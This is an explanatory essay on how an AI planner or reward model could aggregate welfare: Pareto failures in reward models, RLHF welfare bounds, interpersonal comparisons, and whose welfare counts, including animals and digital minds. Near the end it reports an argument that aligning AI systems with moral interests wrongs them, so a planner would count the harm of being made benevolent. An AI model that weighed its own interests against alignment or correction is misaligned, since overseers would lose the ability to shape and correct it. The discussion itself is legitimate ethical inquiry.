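### When training overrules everyone

Real reward models can't score each response independently. They calculate scores from features of the text, and this can violate even weak Pareto, the requirement that if every judge prefers one response to another, it should score higher. Luise Ge and co-authors proved that this can happen when a reward model simply adds up weighted features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that the problem can persist in more flexible models. These include polynomials of any fixed degree, as well as neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited.

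One of their examples needs only a single judge, who gives accuracy twice as much weight as politeness. Answer A scores 1 for politeness and 0 for accuracy, B scores 0 for both, and C scores −0.1 for politeness and 0.1 for accuracy, so she ranks them A, C, B. A reward model is then fitted to her ranking, with the combined size of its two weights fixed. Because A is much more polite than B or C, the fit is best when politeness gets nearly all the weight, about 1.00 against 0.06 for accuracy. Those weights put B above C, but the two answers are so close that this mistake barely worsens the fit. With several judges, the training needs no explicit limit, because disagreement between them keeps the weights small in much the same way.

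Hollender and Kraiczy suggest thinking of the judges as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a company wants its model to follow. A failure of weak Pareto would then mean that the model scores one response above another that is both more helpful and less harmful.

They also show that if the model adds up weighted features, and the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and at equal length, training respects unanimous preferences as long as at least two judges differ. It can still go against a consistent majority. That may not be a serious flaw, since a rule that had to follow the majority exactly would switch completely when support moved from 49% to 51%. The negative results rest on specially constructed cases, so they do not show how often real reward models violate unanimous preferences. But they do show that collecting more of the same data does not solve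 the problem in general, though choosing the comparisons more carefully might.

### From preferences to welfare

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 people would be better off by 0.1 each with one response, and 40 would be better off by 1 each with another. The second response does more good in total, 40 against 6. If everyone reliably picks the response that is better for them, the company sees only a vote of 60 to 40 for the first.

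People who sometimes choose wrongly reveal more about how much they care, because they make fewer mistakes when they care more. Halpern and colleagues report bounds that depend on η, a measure of how reliably people choose what is better for them. When η is large, the standard method achieves no more than about 1/η of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee more than about 2/η. Asking each person for two comparisons can help a great deal, and under some further assumptions it reveals enough about the mix of preferences to maximize any chosen W.

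A maximal lottery is one method that reaches the 2/η limit. It picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery can beat it on average in a majority vote. For Eva, Finn and Gita, it gives each project a one-third chance. This is better suited to a chatbot that answers the same question a million times than to a town that will build only one project.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. It summarizes everything an AI system does by its impact, which is how much more or less of each feature the system delivers on average than random choice would. Suppose a system that distributes food delivers 2 more units of nutrition and 1 fewer of speed. Someone who weights nutrition at 2 and speed at 1 gains 3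 units of welfare, while someone who weights them at 1 and 3 loses 1.

The paper proves that the achievable impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable impacts can also be achieved or approached as closely as one likes. Finding the system with the highest weighted total of welfare is then a linear optimization problem, which computers solve routinely. This gives a coherent objective of the kind Arrow's theorem seemed to rule out. The theorem doesn't apply because the objective uses the strength of people's preferences and gives each person a welfare weight.

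Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same framework to describe ordinary RLHF. If a system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, its average effect on everyone's welfare is the same as if it had picked a random labeller for each question and followed that person's choice. In the worst case, this method can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare, because a majority that hardly cares can outvote a minority that cares a lot. The loss was limited in all four sets of real judgements they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and responses from language models.

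In the last of these, with 2,387 people, some were worse off than if the system had chosen at random, both under RLHF and when the system maximized total welfare. The planner can prevent this by setting a floor on each person's welfare, though this lowers the average. The paper leaves open who should set the floors and the weights. According to the paper, these choices concentrate power in whoever makes them.

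A company that uses RLHF already makes such a choice when it selects labellers. If Eva, Finn and Gita are the only labellers, the three projects tie at 6 points each under Borda's rule. If the company hires a fourth who shares Eva's ranking, the library gets 9 points, the pool 8 and the park 7.

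## How would it weigh one person's gain against another's loss?

A planner that knows how much people gain and lose does not have to count votes. Suppose an AI planner measures how well off Eva, Finn and Gita would be under three possible budgets:

| Budget | Eva | Finn | Gita | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| Mixed | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 192 | 3 |
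| Equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

A planner that adds up welfare chooses Growth, one that multiplies it chooses Mixed, and one that looks only at the worst-off person chooses Equal.

If all of Gita's figures are multiplied by ten, she still ranks the budgets in the same order and would make the same choices. But the sums for Growth, Mixed and Equal become 30, 46 and 60, so the planner that adds switches from Growth to Equal. The minimums become 10, 8 and 5, so the planner that protects the worst-off switches from Equal to Growth. Only the planner that multiplies keeps its choice, Mixed. Gita's behaviour fits both sets of figures equally well, so the planner needs some other reason to prefer one set.

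### What the numbers have to mean

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen worked out how much a planner must know about welfare to escape Arrow's theorem. He first asked which statements about welfare are meaningful. If two sets of welfare numbers make the same meaningful statements true, the planner must rank the options the same way under both. Similarly, 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature, so a sensible rule for turning on the heating cannot depend on which scale is used.

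More precise measurement of each person separately does not help. Suppose the planner knows that Gita would gain twice as much by moving from Growth to Equal as by moving from Growth to Mixed. That is a fact about three budgets, and Arrow's independence condition allows the planner to use only facts about the two it is comparing. As Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains, this is why Sen found that the impossibility remains. To escape it, the planner must compare one person with another. If it also treats everyone alike, its options are roughly these:

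| What the planner can compare | Example | What it can maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Under Growth, Gita is worse off than Eva | The minimum |
| Differences | Eva would lose more than Gita would gain from a switch from Growth to Equal | The sum |
| Levels and differences | Both of these | The sum, the minimum or certain mixtures |
| Ratios | Under Growth, Eva is ten times as well off as Gita | All of these, the product and many others |

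Comparing only welfare levels would also allow a planner to maximize the welfare of the median person, or even of the best-off. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Welfarist Control Design* that we can rule out both by also requiring that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, as long as it does not reverse their positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a case that needs even less information. A planner that knows only who is below a poverty line can choose the budget that leaves the fewest people below it. If the line is at 4, that budget is Equal.

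Roberts shows how limited a planner is if it can compare only levels and differences of welfare. Suppose it thinks welfare levels of 10 and 10 for two people are exactly as good as 8 and 14. If only levels and differences mean anything, rescaling these numbers can't change its judgment, so it must also think 10 and 10 exactly as good as 9 and 12, or 6 and 18. It accepts a loss of 1 for the worse-off person in return for a gain of 2 for the other, however far apart they already are. It also cannot tell a society where everyone is destitute from one where everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to everybody's welfare changes no level comparison and no difference.

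### From the sum to the minimum

Ratio comparisons remove these limits. They let the planner use any member of a family of functions called power means:

W = ((u1^q + u2^q + ... + un^q) / n)^(1/q)

When q is 1, W is the average, which ranks the budgets as the sum does. As q falls, W depends more on the people who are worse off. At q = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, W is the nth root of the product. As q falls without limit, W approaches the minimum.

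| q | Growth | Mixed | Equal | Value of a small gain for Gita under Growth, relative to Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 0 (product) | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 10 |
| −2 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1,000 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | No limit |

Growth wins if q is above about 0.56, and Equal wins if it is below about −1.24. Mixed wins in between.

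Berdoz and Wattenhofer use this family for their AI government. Their theorem about near-optimal policies covers every finite q but not the minimum, which is very hard to estimate from a sample. In a city of a million, a survey of 1,000 residents will nearly always estimate average welfare to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the worst-off person.

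The option with the highest product can change with the starting point of Gita's scale, though not with her units. If the planner adds 10 to each of her original figures, the products become 1,100, 832 and 375, and Growth wins. A planner that multiplies therefore has to choose a benchmark from which to measure each person's gains. Hall and colleagues recommend the product for automated systems that share out scarce resources without knowing how people's units compare, provided there is a natural benchmark, such as a complete loss of service.

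Hall and colleagues give the example of solar power. Suppose two homes can generate 10 and 4 kilowatts, but the grid has room for only 8. An operator that treats each lost kilowatt as equally harmful and minimizes the larger loss will cut 3 from each home, leaving them with 7 and 1. An operator that maximizes the product of the homes' gains, measured from supplying nothing, will let each home supply 4. Hall and colleagues want designers to state which comparisons between people they have assumed, so that people whose output is cut can see why.

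### Can choices fix the units?

The British economist Lionel Robbins doubted that any evidence could establish a common scale for comparing different people's happiness. In 1938 he retold a story about an official in India who tried to explain to a Brahmin why everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he could not think of a scientific way to disprove it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness, though he regarded that as a value judgement.

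Arrow had a similar difficulty. In a 1987 interview quoted in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026), he said he would like to be a utilitarian, but "I have nowhere those utilities come from".

One possible solution is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. Multiplying Gita's figures by ten then makes no difference, and Growth wins with a total of 2, against 1.7 for Mixed and 1 for Equal. But suppose someone proposes a fourth budget, Ruin, which would leave Eva and Finn at 0 and Gita at 1. Ruin can't win, but it becomes Eva's and Finn's new worst option, which shrinks the gap between Growth and Mixed on their scales. Mixed then wins with 2.1, against 2 for both Growth and Equal. This scale also assumes that everyone's best option is equally far above their worst, which the Brahmin would deny.

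### Harsanyi's two arguments

The economist John Harsanyi tried to justify adding up people's utilities by looking at how they choose between gambles. Someone who chooses consistently acts as if maximizing expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem assumes that society also ranks gambles consistently, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever everybody is. It follows that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

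Suppose a coin toss will give Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, or the reverse. Each expects 5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain 5, and society must then be indifferent too. Since society values a gamble at the average of its outcomes, it must value the certain outcome of 5 each exactly halfway between the two possible results of the toss. Adding the utilities meets this requirement, because the sum is 10 in all three cases. Multiplying them gives 25 for the certain outcome and 0 for either result of the toss, and taking the minimum gives 5 and 0, so neither of these rules meets it.

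Someone who cares about equality can reject the premise, because the coin toss is sure to leave either Ann or Ben with nothing. The theorem also does not determine the weights. A planner can multiply Gita's utilities by ten, divide her weight by ten and get the same ranking.

Harsanyi's impartial-observer argument gives each person equal weight. The observer has an equal chance of becoming Eva, Finn or Gita, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who maximizes expected utility will choose the budget with the highest average, which is Growth. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people in similar ignorance, but he thought they would protect the worst-off position, measured by basic goods such as income and liberties rather than by welfare. Manski (2025) observes in *What is the general Welfare?* that each of them claimed all rational people would agree on a rule,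 but they named different rules. Harsanyi's observer must also know how being Gita at 1 compares with being Eva at 10, and the argument does not explain how to make that comparison.

Sen and later the economist John Weymark objected that numbers describing how people gamble need not measure how well off they are. Suppose Ann is indifferent between 25 loaves for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Her expected-utility scale could then assign 0, 5 and 10 to 0, 25 and 100 loaves. The first 25 loaves may do her as much good as the next 75, or every loaf may do her the same amount of good and she dislikes risk. Her choices between gambles would be the same either way. But if Ben is exactly like her, a planner that adds up welfare should divide bread equally between them in the first case and has no reason to prefer any division in the second.

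Caradonna and Raines partly answer this by defining a common unit as a change that raises everybody's utility by the same amount from any starting point, such as moving a little probability from the worst prize in a lottery to the best. They prove that if people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, only Harsanyi's expected utilities, their logarithms, and combinations of the two can share such a unit. This makes his scale much less arbitrary than its critics had suggested. But different units lead to different rules, including Harsanyi's weighted sum, the 0-to-1 scale and the product, and people's preferences do not show which unit to use. Some groups have no common unit, because it requires a change that everyone would welcome. Caradonna and Raines also do not claim that their numbers measure what people feel.

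The choice of measure can reverse which policy the planner prefers. In Caradonna and Raines's tax example, three households spend 1, 1 and 2 in total on two goods, such as fuel and food. Fuel takes 20%, 50% and 80% of their spending, respectively. The planner can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If it counts each household's loss as a share of its spending, the fuel tax does less harm, with a total loss of 0.65 against 0.88 for the food tax. If it adds up a standard money measure of welfare, calculated at prices that make fuel twice as expensive as food, the food tax does less harm, with a total loss of 1.31 against 1.55 for the fuel tax. Caradonna and Raines show that this money measure is not based on a common unit.

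### Rough comparisons

Sen argued that a planner can often manage with a rough comparison. Suppose one unit on Gita's scale is worth k units on Eva's or Finn's. The total is then 20 + k for Growth, 16 + 3k for Mixed and 10 + 5k for Equal. Growth has the highest total if k is below 2, Mixed if it is between 2 and 3, and Equal if it is above 3. A planner that is sure k lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can choose Growth. If k could be anything from 1 to 2.4, the planner can reject Equal but cannot rank Growth against Mixed.

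Sen called this partial comparability. His example was Nero, who supposedly enjoyed himself while Rome burned. A planner could conclude that the fire did more good than harm only by valuing Nero's enjoyment above the losses of all the other Romans combined, and no sensible range of weights includes such a weighting. This approach ranks more outcomes than unanimity does, so it could extend the partial ordering that Korinek and Balwit want socially aligned systems to follow.

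Somebody still has to set the range, and people will disagree about it. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied how to combine different people's comparisons into one. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons include ratios, the only way is to raise each person's figure to some power and multiply the results. For example, if Eva thinks k is 1, Finn thinks it is 4 and they have equal influence, the combined figure is 2. But if the comparisons include only levels and differences, the only way is to adopt one person's comparisons and ignore everyone else's. A planner that asks the public to compare people's welfare may therefore face Arrow's problem again.

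### Could better data settle it?

How far the range could narrow depends on whether k has a true value that nobody has measured yet or has no true value at all. Roberts notes that if planners merely lack the information, they have ways to estimate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which comparisons a planner can justify depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, comparisons are hard to justify, because people directly experience only their own. If it is getting what one wants, the planner can compare people by how close they are to their most preferred outcome, but someone who has learned to want very little will seem to be doing well. If welfare consists of things like resources or the ability to do certain things, comparisons are easier, but somebody has to decide which of them count.

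Suppose brain scans show that a loaf of bread causes twice as much activity in Ben's reward circuits as in Ann's. The planner can conclude that Ben benefits twice as much only if it assumes that equal activity means equal welfare in different brains. It cannot check that assumption directly because it has no separate measure of their welfare.

Surveys have a similar problem. If Ann rates her life 8 out of 10 and Ben rates his 6, they may be equally well off, and Ben may just rate more strictly. Researchers can ask both to rate the same fictional person's life and adjust for the difference, but this assumes that Ann and Ben imagine that life the same way. An AI system trained on the surveys might predict the answers of people who never took one, but it would rely on the same assumption.

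The data are still useful. If scans, reports and behaviour all suggest that a burn hurts Ann about as much as it hurts Ben, the planner has little reason to think it hurts Ben a thousand times more. The Brahmin would have to explain why he is ten times as happy as other people when his nervous system is like theirs. Such evidence cannot prove a value for k, but it can make extreme values hard to defend, which could be enough for the planner to choose Growth in the budget example.

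In practice, planners often fix the scale by convention. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which assign 0 to death and 1 to a year in perfect health. They treat a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 as equal to a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses average survey valuations on this scale when it advises which treatments the health service should pay for. The surveys measure how bad people think various illnesses are, but the scale also assumes, without evidence from the surveys, that a healthy year is worth as much to Ann as to Ben. Manski quotes the tax theorists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, who wrote that the choice of a utility measure is "always strongly value laden".

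### Welfare weights

Economists who analyse taxes express these judgements as welfare weights, which are how much a planner values a small gain for one person relative to the same gain for another. Suppose Hana consumes $20,000 a year and Ivan $100,000, and welfare is the logarithm of consumption. An extra dollar then adds five times as much to Hana's welfare as to Ivan's. A planner that adds up welfare will support a tax that costs Ivan a dollar if more than 20 cents of it reaches Hana. If the planner cares more about inequality and squares that ratio, a dollar for Hana counts as much as 25 for Ivan, and more than 4 cents is enough. Manski complains that researchers choose this degree of concern themselves when they could study what the population wants.

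In 2016 Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed generalized weights, which the planner can set directly according to ideas of fairness. For example, the planner could give less weight to a person whose income came from luck than to someone who earned the same amount through hard work, even if an extra dollar would benefit both equally. This allows for moral views that a sum of utilities leaves out. But Itai Sher showed in 2024 that such weights can lead to inconsistent comparisons of tax policies. An AI planner that followed them one reform at a time might end up back at the policy it started with. Manski objects that Saez and Stantcheva attribute the weights to "society's concerns for fairness", as though some outside authority could say what these are.

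Negishi weights avoid redistribution. In 1960 the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market outcome maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with larger weights for people to whom an extra dollar matters less. Ivan's weight would be five times Hana's, which cancels the greater benefit she gets from a dollar, so the planner sees no reason to move a dollar from him to her. If they swapped fortunes, they would also swap weights, and the planner would approve of the new distribution too. Some climate models use these weights so that their optimal policies don't include large transfers from rich regions to poor ones.

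Cost-benefit analysis has much the same effect when it adds up what people would pay for a policy. Manski discusses a review by two economists who support the method but acknowledge that it gives more weight to the rich, who can pay more. In their example, the method would favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. It is usually defended on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, though it does not require them to pay anything.

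### Adding people's own views about fairness

Manski would rather derive concern for equality from the population's own preferences. He argues that a social welfare function should include the varied views people actually hold about how others should fare, whereas economists usually assume that people care only about their own consumption and leisure.

He illustrates this with a new medical treatment that costs nothing but is in short supply. The planner offers it to a randomly chosen fraction φ of the population. Suppose being offered it is worth 1 to the average person, and the average person's dislike of unequal access is 3φ(1 − φ). This dislike is zero if nobody or everybody has access, and greatest if half do. Average welfare then changes by

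φ − 3φ(1 − φ)

If supplies cover 80% of people, offering the treatment to all of them raises average welfare by 0.32. If supplies cover only half, offering it to that half lowers average welfare by 0.25, and offering it to fewer people also lowers it. The planner would therefore withhold a useful treatment from everyone unless it could supply more than two-thirds of the population.

The same method would count hostile preferences. Manski accepts that some people want more inequality, or want the state to discriminate against certain groups. Fleurbaey says economists usually leave out both altruism and jealousy because what people receive would otherwise depend on how much goodwill or malice others happen to feel. If enough of Gita's neighbours disliked her, a planner that included their feelings might have to give her less. The planner could ignore malicious preferences, but someone would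 have to decide which ones were malicious.

Manski's method also adds up utilities, so it still needs a common unit for them. People also disagree about the form of the social welfare function, W. He suggests that economists could survey the public's preferences among such functions, but the planner would then need a second function to combine the answers. He concedes that this one would have to come from outside the population.

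## Whose welfare would count?

Suppose the factory on the river stands just inside a border, and the people downstream live in the next country. A planner that counts only its own citizens would let the owner make 6 tonnes a day, because that earns him the most. A planner that counts people on both sides of the border would choose 4 tonnes. Both planners are benevolent and well informed, and they add up gains and losses in the same way. They differ only on who has standing, meaning whose welfare enters the social welfare function.

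*The political economy of AI* (Kasy, 2023) lists some of the choices: all citizens, all residents or all humans, with or without future generations and animals.

### Why the list has to come first

If people vote on whose welfare the planner should count, the result depends on who gets to vote. Suppose three people live in the factory's town and four live downstream, and everyone votes for their own interest. A proposal to count the four people downstream loses 3–0 if only the townspeople vote, but passes 4–3 if all seven do.

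Calculating welfare instead of voting does not settle whether the neighbours should count, because the result depends on whose welfare the planner adds up. Counting them would lead the planner to cut output from 6 tonnes to 4, which costs the owner $4 and saves the neighbours $8. The planner should therefore exclude the neighbours if it adds up effects on the town alone, since the cut is then a loss of $4, but include them if it adds up effects on everybody, since the cut is then a net gain of $4.

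*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines proposals for AI systems that would take their ethics from society as a whole. Baum argues that designers have to make three decisions before such a system starts learning: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers may like the approach because it seems to spare them from imposing their own views, but they would still have to make these decisions. Baum's argument is about views, but it applies equally to welfare.

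His example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. This gives standing only to the passengers, even though other people breathe the exhaust. One study he cites found that how a self-driving car is programmed can change its energy use per mile by 13%, which adds up to a lot of energy across all the world's cars.

A process for deciding whose welfare counts can add to its own list. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them, but this required the agreement of the people who already had a vote. A more intelligent AI would still depend on who was given a say at the start. Under one proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, it would work out what humanity would want if people were as intelligent as the AI. Such people might well decide to count pigs, but humans would still be making that decision, because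 the designers had given humanity the first say. People can have good reasons for preferring one list to another, but those reasons have to come from outside the social welfare function.

### Foreigners

A planner can also give foreigners partial weight. If it counts each dollar of damage across the border as w dollars, the factory's best output is 6 − 2w tonnes, so a planner that gives foreigners half weight would choose 5 tonnes.

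The United States government has changed whose losses it counts when estimating the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under President Obama, it counted damage worldwide and estimated the harm at about $50. During President Trump's first term, it counted only damage inside the United States, and the estimate fell to about $7 at the same discount rate.

The difference is even larger for redistribution. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, an extra dollar adds 100 times as much welfare for someone who lives on $1,000 a year as for Ivan, who lives on $100,000. A cosmopolitan planner that adds up welfare would therefore send much of a rich country's income abroad, while a national planner would send money only if its own citizens benefited.

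Even for a national planner, the set of people whose welfare counts can change, because people move. Suppose a nurse would gain 10 units of welfare by immigrating and the existing residents would lose 1 in total. A planner that counts only current residents would keep her out. If she got in anyway and became a resident, the same planner would let her stay, because her welfare would now count.

### Future generations

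Economists often give welfare less weight the later it occurs. Under pure time discounting at a yearly rate δ, welfare t years from now has a weight of e^(−δt):

| Yearly rate | Weight in 50 years | Weight in 200 years | People in 200 years who count as much as one person today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 61% | 14% | 7.4 |
| 3% | 22% | 0.25% | 403 |

Future money can be discounted because future people may be richer. If people in 200 years are 50 times as rich as people today, an extra dollar will add only a fiftieth as much to the logarithm of their consumption. That is a reason to give less to the rich, whenever they live, whereas pure time discounting would give less weight to future people even if they were poor.

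The economist Frank Ramsey condemned discounting future welfare merely because it comes later as a failure of imagination in 1928. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used a discount rate of 0.1% a year, and only to allow for the chance that humanity might die out, which at that rate is about 10% per century. William Nordhaus's early climate models used 3% a year.

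A planner with a low discount rate could require large sacrifices from people alive today. At a discount rate of δ, a gain of 1 unit of welfare every year for ever is worth 1/δ units now. At 3%, the planner would accept a loss of up to 33 units today to secure that gain, and at 0.1% a loss of up to 1,000. With no discounting, the planner would accept any finite loss to secure it.

The planner could ask people what discount rate they want. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people discount gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from −6% a year, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates. Everyone in the studies was also alive at the time, so using their answers would let present people decide how much the welfare of future people counts.

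A low discount rate also requires a more accurate world model. With yearly steps, a rate of 0.1% and the same tolerated loss of 5%, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee would require every probability in the model to be accurate to within about one part in 80 million.

### How many people should there be?

A planner that sets child benefits or builds housing also affects how many people are born, so the length of the list depends partly on the plan. The obvious objectives are total welfare and average welfare. Another is to count only the part of each person's welfare above some threshold, here 2. In this table, 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it:

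| Population | Total | Average | Total above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 10 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 people at 1 | 20,000 | 1.0 | −20,000 |
| 1,000 people at 10 and 10 people at −10 | 9,900 | 9.8 | 7,880 |
| 1,000 people at 10 and 1,000 people at 1 | 11,000 | 5.5 | 7,000 |

However good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living will have more total welfare. Ranking populations by total welfare therefore puts the second population above the first. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

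The average and the threshold avoid this, but both rank the third population, which adds ten people whose lives are miserable, above the fourth, which adds a thousand people whose lives are worth living.

Parfit also showed how hard it is to reject the repugnant conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare level of 10. It is hard to see how adding 1,000 people at level 1, without making the first group worse off, makes things worse. Moving everyone to level 6 then raises total welfare from 11,000 to 12,000 and removes the inequality, which looks like an improvement. Anyone who accepts both steps can repeat them until the population is enormous and everyone's life is barely worth living.

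The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can meet a short list of conditions that each seem hard to deny. One condition is that, of two populations of the same size, the first is better if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second. These theorems are in one way worse for a planner than Arrow's theorem, because they hold even if the planner can compare one person's welfare with another's.

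Twenty-nine philosophers and economists argued in a joint 2021 article that an adequate theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion. Another response is to count only people who will exist whatever the planner does. But large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different plan, so under this rule the planner could ignore nearly all of them.

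### Animals

A planner can look for evidence of animals' preferences in their behaviour and brains, since it cannot ask them. Lame chickens eat more of a feed that contains a painkiller than healthy chickens do. Hermit crabs will leave a poor shell after a weaker electric shock than they will a good one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell and do not merely react by reflex. Baum points out that such evidence needs a lot of interpretation, since no designer knows what it is like to be a cow.

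*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) describes how the debate over which animals count expanded from mammals to other vertebrates, and then to octopuses and their relatives and arthropods such as crabs. Many researchers in this debate argue that when the evidence is uncertain, it is safer to include an animal than to exclude it.

Inclusion still leaves the question of weight. One approach estimates an animal's welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst it can feel, as a share of the same gap in a human. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* reports figures from the research group Rethink Priorities:

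| Animal | Median estimate (human = 1) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

Suppose a new farm rule would improve the lives of 1,000 pigs, each by a fifth of a pig's welfare range, but reduce people's welfare by 20 units, where one unit is a human's full welfare range. If a pig's range is w units, the pigs gain 200w units. At the median estimate of w, that is 103 units, so the rule is well worth adopting. At the lowest estimate, it is only 1 unit, and the planner should reject the rule. At the median estimate for shrimp, about 32 shrimp count as much as one person, so a farm with a million shrimp would count as much as a town of 31,000 people.

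A simpler method estimates welfare range from the number of neurons, raised to some power n. Humans have roughly 400 times as many neurons as chickens. If n is 1, a human's welfare range is 400 times a chicken's. If n is a half, it is 20 times, and if n is 0, the two are equal. Anima International's author is only 55% confident that n is below 1, and cites a colleague who puts the ratio anywhere from one to about 100,000. This uncertainty makes comparing people with chickens much harder than comparing Gita with Eva, so a planner relying on partial comparability could rank very few policies that affect both people and chickens.

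It would rank some, however. Tse, Moret and colleagues, in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025), argue that AI systems should have at least basic concern for animals, on the grounds that we should prevent harm to them when this takes little sacrifice. If people lost half a unit from the farm rule instead of 20, the rule would be worth having even at the lowest estimate for pigs. A planner could adopt many measures with such small losses without settling how much a pig matters, but it would still need a weight for pigs to decide whether people should stop eating them.

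### Digital minds

Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare. If some future system does, it could change the planner's calculation far more than animals would, because people can design and copy it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), describe several ways a digital mind might get more welfare from the same resources than a human can. It might run much faster than a brain, and so fit more experience into a year, or have a wider range of feeling. It might also be cheap to run.

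Suppose Hana needs $20,000 a year to live well, and a digital mind needs $20 of electricity to be equally well off. Every dollar then produces a thousand times as much welfare if it goes to digital minds, so a planner that adds up welfare would keep creating them until nothing was left for Hana. A planner that looks only at the worst-off individual would not starve Hana to create happy digital minds, but anyone could take control of its budget by creating a mind that suffered more than anybody else.

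Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who disagree about digital minds could compromise. If these minds made the world vastly richer and received 99.99% of the resources, humans could still live very well on the remaining 0.01%. Someone who cared only about total welfare would lose almost nothing by agreeing. The planner would need to be told to respect that share, though, because the goal of maximizing total welfare gives it no reason to stop at 99.99%.

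It is also unclear how to count digital minds. Suppose a company runs a million copies of one contented program, and every copy goes through exactly the same states. These might be a million lives or one life running on a million machines. If each copy counts, anyone with enough computers can shift the plan by making more copies, much as adding another version of the park answer changed which answer won in a reward model. If identical copies count only once, the company could turn one beneficiary into a million by showing each copy a slightly different picture.

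The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid this problem by never building AI systems that merit standing. Baum replies that such systems might be among the most capable, so giving them up could be a large loss. Yampolskiy's approach would also require a reliable test for standing, which nobody has.

The planner's own welfare might also count. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that if AI systems with human-level abilities have moral interests, aligning them would probably wrong them in several ways, including deception, confinement and something like brainwashing. If so, a planner with moral interests would have to count the harm done to it in making it benevolent.

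Economists' models mostly don't count the welfare of AI systems. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. Their planner chooses how much of the systems' capital to tax each year for human use and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate equals the human discount rate, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4%. If the AI systems had welfare, the planner would also have to count the welfare they lost to the tax.

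### A short list or a long one?

Counting only the welfare of living citizens fits the idea that a government acts for the people who authorize it. Citizens pay for the plan and have to obey it, so they can reasonably expect it to serve them. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin treated it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Philosophers in the social contract tradition add that justice is a matter of fair terms between those who can help or harm one another. This argument from reciprocity would exclude shrimp, which cannot keep an agreement, and people born in 200 years, who can do nothing for us.

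Taken strictly, both arguments exclude babies, who have neither authorized a government nor done anything for it in return. They also allow the factory to poison the people downstream if those people are foreign and too weak to retaliate.

A third argument is that a long list is politically impossible. If a planner sent half the country's income abroad or spent it on shrimp welfare, voters would soon switch it off, and then it would help nobody. But this argument is about what a planner can do, not whose welfare it should count. A planner could count foreigners fully, conclude that voters will tolerate only a little foreign aid, and send that much.

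The main argument for a long list is impartiality. A burn hurts just as much across a border or 200 years from now. Many past exclusions now look like mistakes, and a writer for Anima International compares indifference to animals with the acceptance of slavery by intelligent people. Baum warns that leaving sentient animals off an AI's list risks atrocities on the scale of today's factory farms or worse. He notes that robots already manage livestock in some places and could treat the animals more harshly if they learned their values only from farm managers.

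But caution does not always favour counting more beings. A person's body contains about 38 trillion bacteria. If each had a trillionth of a human's moral weight, together they would outweigh the person about 38 to 1. A planner that counted everything with some tiny chance of feeling could neglect people for the sake of things that feel nothing.

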